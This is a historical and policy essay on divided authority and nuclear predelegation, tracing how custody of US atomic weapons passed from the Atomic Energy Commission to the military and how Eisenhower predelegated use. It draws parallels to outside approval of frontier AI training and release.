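# Decision speed and emergency delegation: nuclear predelegation and divided authority over frontier AI

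## Divided authority, advance delegation and decision speed

Under divided authority, sometimes called split authority, two separate bodies must agree before anyone takes an action considered too dangerous for one to approve alone. The body that must add its agreement is the second approver. The United States built the atomic bomb under such a rule. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use the bomb against any other country without each other's consent, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a historical primer from The President and the Bomb.

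If one of the two bodies says there is no time to ask the other for approval, the other can still insist on being asked and accept that its answer may come too late. The first body can also act anyway and explain afterwards. Or the two can agree beforehand on the conditions under which the first may act alone. This last option is predelegation, which is advance permission, usually from a superior to a subordinate, to act under stated conditions without asking again. A predelegation that lasts until someone withdraws it is a standing delegation.

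American officials were worrying about delay before they had settled who could order a nuclear attack. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked for a formal study of who should have that authority, so that "there will be no delay in acting" if an enemy struck suddenly. The answer, that September, was the president. Within a decade President Eisenhower was giving commanders advance instructions for cases in which they could not reach him. Since 2023 people have asked related questions about frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They ask whether a developer should need anyone else's agreement before it trains or releases one, and whether that agreement would last when new versions are frequent and rivals are close.

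A second approver can also lose its say through ordinary renegotiation, without any emergency. By early 1946 Washington and London had reduced the Quebec Agreement's promise of consent to "prior consultation", so Britain could give its views but could no longer refuse. A new arrangement cancelled the agreement in 1948, and in 1950 President Truman told the British prime minister only that he wished to keep him informed.

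### Custody, command and civilian control

Custody is physical possession of a weapon or system, while command is the right to order its use. The glossary of *AFMAN21-203* (2026), a U.S. Air Force manual on accounting for nuclear weapons, defines custody as the safekeeping of weapons and control over their movement, their transfer and access to them, and does not include the right to fire them.

Separating custody of nuclear weapons from the authority to use them can slow their use. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the weapons by default. The president could direct it to hand them over to the armed forces, which could not use them before receiving them. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) cites a provision of current federal law that still lets the president order civilian agencies to deliver weapons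 to the Defense Department. Custody can also move by emergency transfer, a rule that shifts it from one body to another once someone declares an emergency. The commission and the Defense Department agreed on such a rule in 1956. Transferring custody does not transfer the right to use the weapons, at least on paper. A memorandum that Truman approved in 1952 gave the Defense Department custody of part of the stockpile but left the decision on use with the president.

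NATO took the separation further by assigning custody and delivery to different countries. Under a U.S. Department of Defense manual, an American custodial unit keeps the warheads that an allied unit would deliver. NATO commanders send the mission order to the allied unit, and American commanders send the release order to the custodial unit. The Americans hand over the weapon only when a valid order has come through both channels. The custodial unit normally receives, at the same time, permission to transfer the weapon and to release it for use, so an allied unit would seldom hold a warhead that it may not yet fire.

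Civilian control means that civilians, elected or appointed, decide what the armed forces do. Eight former US secretaries of defense and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out its principles in *To Support and Defend* (2022), an open letter published in War on the Rocks. All three branches of government share this control, and operational orders run from the president through the civilian secretary of defense to the military commanders. Officers must carry out a legal order even if they think it is a mistake, because civilians have "the right to be wrong". According to the letter, the system can respond quickly in a crisis but was designed to be deliberative.

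Civilian control of nuclear weapons can exist without divided authority. In the United States, a civilian, the president, decides alone whether to order a launch. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that the president needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

### The always/never dilemma

A country that relies on nuclear weapons to deter attack wants them always to work when its leaders properly order their use, and never to go off by accident or on an unauthorized order. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the conflict between these aims the always/never dilemma. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Feaver (2017) explained why neither aim can take absolute priority. An enemy that believes a clever first strike would leave the arsenal unusable has a reason to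 launch one, but a single unauthorized detonation could start an escalation that ends in catastrophe.

Both goals take money and engineering. "Always" requires communications designed to survive an attack and crews trained to act under any conditions. "Never" requires procedures to authenticate orders, sensors that block a detonation unless the weapon has gone through the physical sequence of a real delivery, and permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks that keep a weapon unusable by those who hold it until they receive a code. A measure that helps with one goal often hurts the other. Feaver gives the example of predelegation, which may defeat an enemy's plan to cut off the leadership but raises the risk that a confused or disobedient officer uses a weapon. He thinks no balance stays right for long, because threats and technology change.

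Feaver and Geers's 2017 book chapter, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, adds a third demand, which turns the dilemma into what they call a trilemma. Political leaders wanted civilian control of nuclear weapons to be far stricter than for any conventional weapon. This demand goes beyond "never". If a general fires exactly as instructions the president signed two years earlier direct, the use is authorized and "never" is intact, but no civilian has looked at the situation and decided. Strict control can also make the original dilemma worse, as when warheads in civilian storage are safe from a rash commander but hours away from the aircraft that would carry them.

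### Predelegation, succession and devolution

Planners who feared that a surprise attack would kill the president, or cut off communication with him, had more than one way to let someone else act in his place. Under succession, the office and all its powers pass to the next available person in line: the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, then cabinet members in the order Congress created their departments. Feaver and Geers doubt that succession would work fast enough, because one attack on Washington could kill most of the people on the list, and few of the rest would know the war plans.

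Devolution of command transfers only the role of commander in chief, not the presidency, first to the secretary of defense and then down through the senior officers. This is faster, but Feaver and Geers think its legal basis is weak and doubt that civilian leaders would ever agree to cede so much authority to the military automatically. It could also produce several commanders at once if an official lost contact, a successor took over, and the first official then regained contact.

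Feaver and Geers judge predelegation preferable to the alternatives for several reasons. The president's advance instructions stand in for the order he would presumably have given, so nobody takes his place and a commander who follows the instructions acts legally. The president can make them as tight or as loose as he likes and can take back control once communications return. They also cost almost nothing, whereas a communications network that could survive every attack would be ruinously expensive even if engineers could build it. Speed is only part of the case for predelegation. Surprise also counted, as did specialization, since only a small group had the training to fight a nuclear war.

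The same two scholars set out serious objections. Someone has to decide how far down the ranks the permission goes and write conditions for situations that "can only dimly be imagined". Narrow conditions may not cover the crisis that occurs, but broad ones leave much to the judgment of an officer under attack. Revoking the authority is simple in theory but would be hard in a crisis that changes by the minute. Openness is also a problem, because presidents are supposed to publish their delegations of authority in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but never did so for nuclear weapons.

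### Formal authority and the ability to act

The legal case for predelegation depends on distinguishing formal authority, which stays with the president, from practical control, which the commander gets while the conditions for delegation hold. Predelegation relies on the commander to respect those conditions, because a lock that could stop him from exceeding them would also stop him from acting when nobody is left to send the code. Feaver and Geers point out that he must hold everything a legitimate launch order requires, so he could make an unauthorized order look genuine to everyone below him.

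People can have the ability to use nuclear weapons without the authority to use them. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019), a paper on nuclear command systems, defines delegation as ceding the ability to use the weapons, "irrespective of the authority to do so". By that definition, every nuclear state delegates at some point, but the timing differs. Narang expects Pakistan to delegate early in a crisis and China very late in a war, while the United States did so in peacetime for much of the Cold War. American submarine crews are the clearest example. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of US launch authority, they remained technically able to fire their missiles without contact with the national leadership until 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting coded control devices.

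Conversely, a president has the authority to launch nuclear weapons but cannot personally do so. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, explained in an interview carried by Ideastream Public Media (2017) that only the military holds the contents of a launch order, including the authorization codes. The military also supplies most of the information and the options from which the president chooses. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this can leave civilian control formally complete but weak in practice.

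Tighter rules do not reliably close the gap. Feaver told the senators that procedures matter more than locks, and people more than procedures. He described a "paradox of control", in which higher levels of command impose restrictions that make it hard for subordinates to do their jobs, so the subordinates find ways around them, and their superiors may not know. This is a reason to check how people work under any approval rule from day to day.

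### Three kinds of time pressure

Decision tempo is how quickly a decision must be made relative to the time the second approver needs. People can mean quite different things by "there is no time."

The nuclear case is one of short warning, in which a single decision is due before anyone can reach the person who must approve it. The Congressional Research Service says a long-range missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Detecting the launch and transmitting orders would use some of that time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. This deadline is partly a choice, because it applies if the United States wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. A president could also wait, since bombers can take off early and submarines might well survive.

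Decision frequency creates pressure when decisions arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only once CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Until then, the deadline would work much like a standing delegation that takes effect when CAISI has a backlog.

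Competitive urgency comes from the claim that delay lets a rival get ahead. A developer with a finished model might argue that a month of outside testing would give a competitor the lead. Some company safety policies already contain competitor clauses, which change the company's obligations according to what rival developers do. Under competitive urgency, the developer can still reach the second approver, but the two disagree about how harmful waiting would be, and the estimate usually comes from the side that wants to act.

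The three pressures can have different remedies. For short warning, Feaver advises buying time, through missile defenses or through communications that connect the president with advisers immediately; a narrow predelegation can cover the cases that remain. Neither would help a review office that has more models than it can evaluate, which needs more evaluators or a rule that separates minor changes from major ones. Evidence about the rival, or an obligation that also binds the rival, would help with competitive urgency. Standing permission for one actor would relieve all three pressures, which makes it tempting even where a narrower fix would be enough.

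### Which AI decisions could need two approvals

A developer could need someone else's agreement at four points: before it starts a large training run, before its own staff use the model internally, before it releases the model, and each time it updates a model already in use. Release gets most of the attention but comes late in this sequence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper from the safety group Apollo Research, treats internal use as a governance matter in its own right, because a company can apply its best model to valuable work such as automating AI research while outsiders have no access to it. A review that begins at release misses this earlier use. When a model is updated, approval of the previous version may be a poor guide to the new one, but a full review of every change would soon bring back the problem of frequency.

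Most such approvals are company policy or proposals, not law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organization METR, finds that developers' policies set conditions for halting development or deployment and call for evaluations before deployment, during training and afterwards. The companies wrote these commitments themselves and can rewrite them. US government testing before release is also voluntary. *Check Before Launch*, in which the think tank Third Way argues for making it mandatory, objects that developers can withdraw at any time and that CAISI has a budget of only $15 million. The developer holds the model and decides what to do with it, so in nuclear terms it has both custody and command. An outside approver with no legal power depends on the developer's cooperation.

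The government has other powers that can work as a veto. On June 12, 2026, it used an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5. A general approval requirement would need new legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. All three were still proposals in early December 2026.

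## The Atomic Energy Commission's loss of custody, 1946 to 1961

Congress divided authority over the atomic bomb in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which required the president to transfer every atomic weapon and weapon part to the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five civilians. The weapons had no coded locks, so the commission's possession of them was the main physical barrier to a strike that the president had not ordered.

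Section 6 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president order the commission, "from time to time", to hand weapons over to the services for whatever use he thought national defense required. A Military Liaison Committee of officers could also take any complaint about the commission to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, who could take it to the president for a final decision. The commission could refuse a request from the military but not an order from the president, so it kept the bombs only as long as presidents wanted it to. The Section 6 clause dealt only with custody, and Congress left it substantially unchanged when it rewrote the act in 1954, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a commentary on the law.

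### Truman's refusal in 1948

In April 1947 the commission held only about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). The military wanted custody of them. Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, answered that the bombs were too complicated for the services to maintain. The officers replied that nobody should go to war with a weapon he had never handled. They also objected to dividing authority over the weapons between the commission and the military, warning in a 1948 memorandum that wherever "two masters" control a single function, "there is room for failure to act".

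James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, took the request to President Truman on July 21, 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the meeting in *The Most Awful Responsibility* from the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Forrestal argued that split control risked confusion and delay in a surprise attack, that crews needed practice with the real weapon, that the military could store bombs closer to where it would need them, and that experience in handling them would improve later designs. Lilienthal treated custody as a matter of principle for the president to settle. Truman told the officers, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." Two days later he rejected the request.

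Truman's official reasons were public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. Forrestal wrote in his diary that Truman had also privately mentioned the coming election and offered to reconsider the question afterwards. Truman had limited trust in the services, too. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Defense Department, quotes him as not wanting "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. His budget director, James Webb, thought it a "terrible prospect" to give the bombs to services that were busy fighting each other.

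The refusal kept custody with the commission, but the military still took over the work. The services trained people so they could take custody whenever a president allowed it, and the commission, short of staff, came to depend on them. By 1950 about 1,500 trained military personnel were inspecting and maintaining the stockpile under the commission's supervision. One storage site, Baker, had eleven commission employees and roughly 500 military personnel. In March 1951 Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, told a meeting with the Military Liaison Committee that the commission's custody had become an empty concept.

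### From bomb casings to complete weapons

In the early bombs, the nuclear core was a separate capsule that a crew had to put into the much larger non-nuclear assembly before the bomb could work. Wainstein and colleagues regard this separation as the key to how the dispute ended, because officials could settle custody one component at a time.

The commission itself proposed the first step in March 1950, when it offered to hand over the non-nuclear parts of the stockpile. On June 14 Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 assemblies for training. War broke out in Korea less than two weeks later. The military then asked to store non-nuclear assemblies near its bombers overseas, so that in an emergency only the cores would have to cross the ocean. By the end of July, 89 sets were in Britain, while the cores stayed in the United States in the commission's custody.

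On April 6, 1951, Truman authorized the transfer of nine complete weapons. Dean had assumed he would give his views, alongside the secretaries of state and defense, before any such decision. He learned of the request indirectly and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided by the time he saw Dean that afternoon. Truman made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, his personal representative for custody of the bombs, which went to Guam that June. Dean saw the transfer as the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility over a portion of our war ...", according to a history of the custody question attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961), which the White House aide Sam Belk sent to President Kennedy's national security adviser.

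That same spring, the commission and the liaison committee jointly proposed giving the Defense Department enough cores to match the assemblies it already had. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, rejected the offer as "untimely" without explaining why. By December they had changed their minds about the general question of custody and were complaining that divided responsibility harmed the country.

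By May 1952 the commission was hardly resisting. In a memorandum that month, Dean (1952) measured the national interest in atomic weapons by "readiness to deliver effectively atomic attack when ordered" and offered to work out a plan for giving the military more of them. But the commission did object strongly to vague wording in an earlier draft of the custody guidelines that Truman approved that September, according to *NSC Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018). The final version kept the decision on use with the president but gave the Defense Department all weapons kept overseas, and as many at home as "operational flexibility and military readiness" might require. Because that phrase set no number, the military's share could grow without any further change of principle.

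President Eisenhower took office in January 1953. Within months, in the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1953), the acting secretaries of state and defense recommended transferring all completed weapons to the Pentagon. On June 20 Eisenhower approved transferring only enough cores to match the non-nuclear assemblies already overseas, and only to places where the United States could decide on deployment alone, which in practice meant Guam and aircraft carriers.

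The yearly count by Wainstein and colleagues shows how custody shifted from the Commission to the military. The military shares are calculated from their figures, which match the end-of-June totals in the Defense Department's history.

| End of June | Commission | Armed forces | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | under 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
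| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The commission's own holdings more than tripled between 1953 and 1959. It lost its dominant position mostly because the stockpile was growing so quickly and so much of the growth went to the services. According to *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012), the country had around 1,000 weapons when Eisenhower took office, all but "a few dozen" of them in civilian hands. When he left in January 1961, it had some 18,000, about 90 percent of them under military control. "A few dozen" is more than the nine military weapons in the table, but the difference is small compared with the change that followed.

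### Dispersal and the 600-kiloton rule

Until 1954, each transfer covered a particular batch of weapons for a particular purpose. Then the Defense Department began planning to spread the stockpile across bases at home and abroad. That year it obtained authority to deploy complete weapons to Britain, Morocco and West Germany. By October it had requested about 45 percent of the stockpile.

Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, recommended in December that civilians keep custody of the weapons even after dispersal, but his commission sided with the Pentagon. Eisenhower approved the plan, writing that he would direct the numbers "in separate actions from time to time as heretofore". Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, relayed the decision to the Joint Chiefs and told them that only transfers of additional components would need further presidential approval. The Department of Defense's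 history notes the apparent difference in meaning and finds no sign that anyone argued about it.

The commission's last real resistance was to giving up thermonuclear weapons. In August 1955 Eisenhower let it keep custody of dispersed weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. These weapons could be kept on a military base or a ship, but their cores had to stay in a compartment that the commission controlled or travel with one of its custodians. While the commission had custody, nobody could insert a live core unless the custodian agreed and was present.

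The arrangement irritated the services almost at once. If a crew loaded a bomber before the transfer order came, it had to unload the weapon to install the core. An aircraft that fled a threatened base with an incomplete bomb had to land somewhere before it could attack. The services also complained about transport costs and escorts. Wilson worried that a civilian aboard a warship, even one with a cover story, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. He told Strauss in April 1956 that dual custody served no real purpose.

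The commission kept its title to the weapons by letting military officers guard them on its behalf. An agreement of June 4, 1956, allowed officers to act as its custodians on ships and aircraft, and in February 1957 Eisenhower extended the practice to every dispersed location. The commission's custody was meant to keep high-yield bombs out of the armed forces' control, but at these locations members of the armed forces now exercised that custody. In early 1959 Eisenhower stopped distinguishing weapons by yield and ordered all dispersed weapons transferred to the armed forces. The commission kept only the Joint Chiefs' general reserve, in domestic storage sites.

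### The agreement of May 4, 1956

During these arguments over weapons at bases, the commission still held a large stockpile at its own sites, and the military worried about getting it out in time. The commission and the military had been improving their emergency transfer plans since 1948. In 1953 the commission estimated that an order would reach a storage site twelve minutes after the president acted. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, objected that this assumed ideal conditions, when in a real emergency officials would have to notify many people at scattered sites. A practice alert in June 1955 supported his objection, showing that serious delays were possible in authorizing and announcing a transfer even when no attack had disrupted the officials involved.

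The commission's chairman and the deputy secretary of defense wrote jointly to Eisenhower about the problem on March 23, 1956. Their plan kept written memoranda for normal peacetime transfers. In urgent cases, the secretary of defense could telephone the president, who would approve by telephone. In a "Defense Emergency" the transfer would be automatic. They assured him that a transfer was only preparatory and did not imply authority to use the weapons. Eisenhower was separately starting to issue advance instructions on their use. He approved the plan on April 4, and a month later the two agencies signed the *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* (1956).

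Its first paragraph defined a Defense Emergency as any one of these conditions:

- A member of the "Sino-Soviet Bloc" made a major attack on American forces overseas, or on allied forces in any theater, and a commander of one of the Joint Chiefs' commands or a higher authority confirmed it.
- Anyone made an overt attack of any type on the United States, with the same confirmation.
- The head of the Continental Air Defense Command, or a higher authority, declared an air defense readiness or emergency condition, or issued or confirmed a yellow or red air warning.

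The last of these allowed the bombs to change hands on a warning, before any attack. Paragraph 2 covered all finished weapons in storage except those red-tagged as temporarily unavailable. Weapons still in production would follow as fast as practicable.

Paragraph 6 named seven commanders who could declare the emergency, in addition to higher authorities. They headed the Alaskan, Atlantic, European, Far East and Pacific commands, the naval forces in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. The Defense Department could add more commanders merely by notifying the commission.

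Once one of them had declared an emergency, the military commander at each storage site, or his representative, filled in a one-page certificate with blanks for who had declared it and for a code word. Each commission custodian who received the certificate had to release all the finished weapons he held immediately. The rule applied at every site, whatever region was under threat, so a declaration from Alaska could have released the bombs in New Mexico.

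The code word was the only real check the commission had left. The commission and the Defense Department chose it jointly. The commission then gave it to its custodians, and the Defense Department gave it to its commanders, a few of their deputies and staff, and higher authorities. A custodian could therefore tell whether the message was genuine, but he had no right to ask whether the emergency was real.

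Even this check did not apply to an air defense alert. Under paragraph 4, the custodian received a different certificate with no space for a code word, because the Defense Department thought sending a code word would interfere with established air defense procedures. The agreement treated the air defense commander's declarations as authentic without further proof. The weakest authentication therefore applied to the fastest trigger, which was also the only one that did not require an attack.

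The president and the commission's chairman would receive an immediate report once a transfer had begun. Paragraph 8 required the military to return the weapons promptly when the emergency ended, but the same commanders, or a higher authority, decided when it had ended. The agreement had no time limit and no provision for the commission to recall the weapons. Eisenhower could have withdrawn his directive at any time, but until he or a successor did, it delegated his power to order transfers.

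Sources disagree on when the memorandum took effect. Its cover page gives May 4, the day both parties signed, and the Defense Department's history gives the same date. Paragraph 9 sets July 1 as the date for implementation, while the summary that Belk forwarded in 1961 gives June 1. The signed text is the better authority, and nothing in it supports June 1. Its two dates are consistent if the agencies were bound from May 4 and had until July to distribute code words and certificates.

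In his April letter to Strauss, Wilson also asked that commanders be able to load complete high-yield weapons in situations short of a Defense Emergency, such as early intelligence of a possible attack or signs of sabotage near a base. The June 4 agreement allowed this.

### The 1960 revision

Automatic transfer lasted less than four years. Eisenhower approved a new memorandum on February 3, 1960, and it took effect on March 4. Under it, a declaration of emergency no longer released weapons by itself. The Joint Chiefs or a higher authority had to order the transfer, which they could do at any time after the declaration, and every order had to include a code word. The memorandum also ended the air defense commander's exemption. In some respects the new rule was broader. It let the head of the joint American and Canadian air defense command declare an emergency, and it covered red-tagged weapons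 that were still usable, if the local commander wanted them.

The revision tightened control in one sense, because a single regional commander could no longer set off the release of the whole reserve. But the military had little left to gain from the automatic rule, since Eisenhower's transfer directives for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left less than 10 percent of the stockpile with the commission. The commanders already had everything they expected to use first, and the Department of Defense's history says that the change did not affect their ability to respond. The revision gave the Joint Chiefs the power to order a transfer and returned no discretion to civilians below the president and the secretary of defense.

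### How much speed explains

The commission lost custody of the bombs through what Wellerstein describes as "a lot of little, tiny decisions", each adding slightly to military control. He traces them to intertwined changes in the strategic situation (including the need for rapid use), the commission's attitude and the design of the weapons. He does not try to separate the effects of these changes, but the documents allow a rough test.

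In 1948 Forrestal's argument from speed was weaker than he made it sound. The Air Force had only two teams able to assemble atomic bombs, and each needed 24 to 36 hours per bomb. General George Kenney, who led the Strategic Air Command, warned that five days might pass before even one loaded aircraft could take off. Asking the president for the bombs would have added very little to that delay. By 1953 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and the means to deliver them, and the U.S. armed forces had far more aircraft ready to attack. Minutes now mattered, and the need for speed best explains the 1956 agreement, which responded to a delay officials had seen in an exercise.

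It also explains much of the dispersal, although the problem there was distance. The Joint Chiefs' plan of June 1955 was based on commanders' intention to use most of their atomic weapons within days of the start of a war, too soon to count on fresh supplies from the United States. Spreading the weapons out would also make them harder for an enemy to destroy. But the weapons could be stored near the bombers without being transferred to the military. The 600-kiloton rule kept weapons at the front in civilian custody for more than three years. This arrangement caused some delay, as the trouble with the cores shows, as well as expense and frustration.

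The Pentagon's case for full custody relied heavily on cost and administrative friction. The Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, the acting secretary's 1953 statement, gives six reasons. One is readiness to carry out war plans. The others include duplicate facilities, the need for two parallel chains of officials to agree on every detail, outsiders learning too much about war plans, and the difficulty of budgeting. None of the six mentions how much warning the country would have of an attack, and most would have applied equally if it could count on a week's warning.

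Changes in weapon design only partly explain why the commission lost custody. Newer bombs had sealed cores, so there was no removable capsule for a civilian to keep in a separate room. Wellerstein cautions against making too much of this, because the government could have ordered different designs if civilian custody had been its main concern. American practice in NATO supports his view. Americans guarding warheads for allied armies could keep a sealed weapon's arming plug, without which it would not detonate, until the order to fire arrived. The commission's custodians might have done the same at American bases.

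The change in the commission is harder to weigh, partly because it was uneven. Lilienthal fought because he believed that an agency's early habits would fix its later powers. Dean was dismayed in 1951, but a year later he offered to help the military get more weapons. Strauss resisted twice and won the 600-kiloton rule the second time, so the commission could still obtain something when it pushed. According to the summary that Belk forwarded, the commission made no concerted effort for civilian control after the spring of 1956. Wellerstein thinks that later commissioners either considered the fight less relevant or trusted the military more. They had some reason to trust it, since military crews had been looking after the commission's bombs for years.

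Speed alone does not seem to explain the transfers. Under an agreement in place by 1956, the services would receive the home stockpile as soon as one of their own commanders declared an emergency, so civilians could have kept it the rest of the time. But Eisenhower continued to transfer weapons in peacetime, and three years after the agreement the military held more than two-thirds of them.

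## Eisenhower's advance authorization to use nuclear weapons, 1956 to 1960

Having custody of nuclear weapons did not give the armed forces permission to use them. President Eisenhower worked out that permission during the same years. At a meeting on December 19, 1958, he approved a plan to spread more weapons among bases, then took up a draft of advance instructions telling commanders when they could use the weapons without asking him. According to the minutes, published as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he felt there was an "increasing lack of control on these weapons". General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that dispersal reduced control but warned that weapons stored elsewhere might not reach a commander in time.

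By then one kind of advance permission, for air defense, was more than two years old.

### The air defense authorization of April 1956

In February 1955 a panel of outside experts under James Killian, the president of MIT, reported to Eisenhower on the danger of surprise attack. The panel wanted nuclear warheads to become the main armament of American air defense. Supporters reasoned that antiaircraft weapons of the time were too inaccurate to hit fast, high-flying bombers reliably, and that a nuclear blast could destroy a bomber even with a near miss.

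Until then, any use of an atomic weapon had needed the president's explicit permission. The panel thought officials might be unable to get it in the short, hectic period after radar detected the bombers, so it asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) reports this request. It is a collection of documents from the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records. The panel saw little danger to people on the ground, because the warheads were small and would explode at high altitude. It estimated that firing all of them would release about as much energy as one strategic bomb.

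The Joint Chiefs raised the general question of advance permission a year later, in a memorandum of February 15, 1956. At a National Security Council meeting that month, Eisenhower asked the members to imagine a commander whose radar shows enemy bombers about to attack him. Knight-Boyle recounts that he suggested the commander would use every weapon at hand. On March 15, after considering the chiefs' memorandum, Eisenhower added a sentence to the country's basic national security policy that reserved to the president any authorization "as may be given in advance". The sentence gave nobody permission, but it established that a president could grant it. The President and the Bomb reads this as a hint at predelegation.

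Eisenhower granted advance authorization for air defense a month later. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by the National Security Council's executive secretary for the president's national security aide, dates the approval to April 18. The Joint Chiefs' later instructions to the Atlantic commander, which the State Department published as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, give April 19. The authorization covered air attacks on the United States and its territories, as well as the coastal zones where approaching aircraft had to identify themselves. It took effect on December 7, 1956, through revised interception procedures. The Air Force declared its first nuclear air defense rocket, the Genie, operational on January 1, 1957. By 1961 air defense weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

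The authorization was supposed to be secret, but in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, head of the Continental Air Defense Command, told *U.S. News & World Report* that he could use any weapon he had against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". He added that he would probably be on the telephone to people at the time. Hardly anyone reacted until a *New York Times* reporter cited the interview a year later. The deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, then learned that the Pentagon had approved the article. A later order had withdrawn permission to discuss the subject, but its wording was so broad that Partridge was unsure whether it applied to his command, and he disregarded it. The misunderstanding concerned only publicity, but it shows that a commander with advance authority to use nuclear weapons could misread an order from Washington.

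### The wider authorization of May 22, 1957

Meanwhile, officials at the State and Defense departments were drafting a much broader permission. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* ("expenditure" was the official word for use), describes a version from February 1957. It let a commander act if he could not obtain a decision from the president, or if he judged that time and circumstances did not permit one. A commander can test the first condition by trying to reach the president, but the second requires him to judge, while under attack, whether he can wait for an answer given the state of the battle.

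The draft also barred commanders from using nuclear weapons against a minor attack or to defend minor American forces. They could use only the size and number of weapons necessary, only against necessary military targets, and had to report any use to the president immediately.

*Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smith and Bowie, 1957), a May 15 memorandum to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, recommended that the State Department accept advance authority for the head of the Strategic Air Command if a nuclear attack cut communication with the president. Eisenhower approved the new authorization a week later. It kept the air defense provision and extended it to attacks by sea on the United States. It also covered the defense of American forces abroad and in international waters against the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States.

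Before the new provisions could take effect, the Defense Department had to write implementing instructions, the State Department had to agree to them, and Eisenhower had to approve them. He approved a version in early 1959, subject to revision, and specific instructions for the Strategic Air Command and the European and Atlantic commands followed late that year. Officials were still revising the basic text on May 12, 1960. A permission meant for situations with no time to spare took roughly two and a half years to reach the commanders. The delay allowed Eisenhower to object to the wording several times.

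### What the instructions allowed

The commanders who held the authority were called Authorizing Commanders. They included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, and according to Feaver and Geers there were up to seven in total. According to a National Security Archive press release (2001), the secretary of defense could also order retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States if he could not communicate with the president or a successor.

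The drafters defined an attack as "a major hostile assault" large enough to pose an immediate and vital military threat to the United States or its major forces. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the examples in the text: a submarine launching missiles at the United States, aircraft bombing or strafing a major American force, Soviet or Chinese troops making a major assault on an area abroad where large American forces were stationed, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

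The rules were looser where a nuclear explosion seemed less likely to start a general war. The table combines Lay's summary, the Joint Chiefs' instructions and an account by the National Security Archive. That account draws on the full text of the 1957 authorization and a White House summary from 1964, when the rules were still essentially Eisenhower's.

| Attack | When a commander could act alone | What he could strike |
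|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threatening the United States | At once, without consulting the president | The attackers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
| Major attack on American forces overseas | If he could not reach the president, or had to act to avert a catastrophic defeat | The hostile forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack |
| Nuclear attack on the United States | If the attack was authenticated and communication with the president was impossible | The country responsible, including its territory |

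Eisenhower considered using nuclear weapons against military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter". If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States or its forces abroad, a senior commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president first, as far as he could without losing his command.

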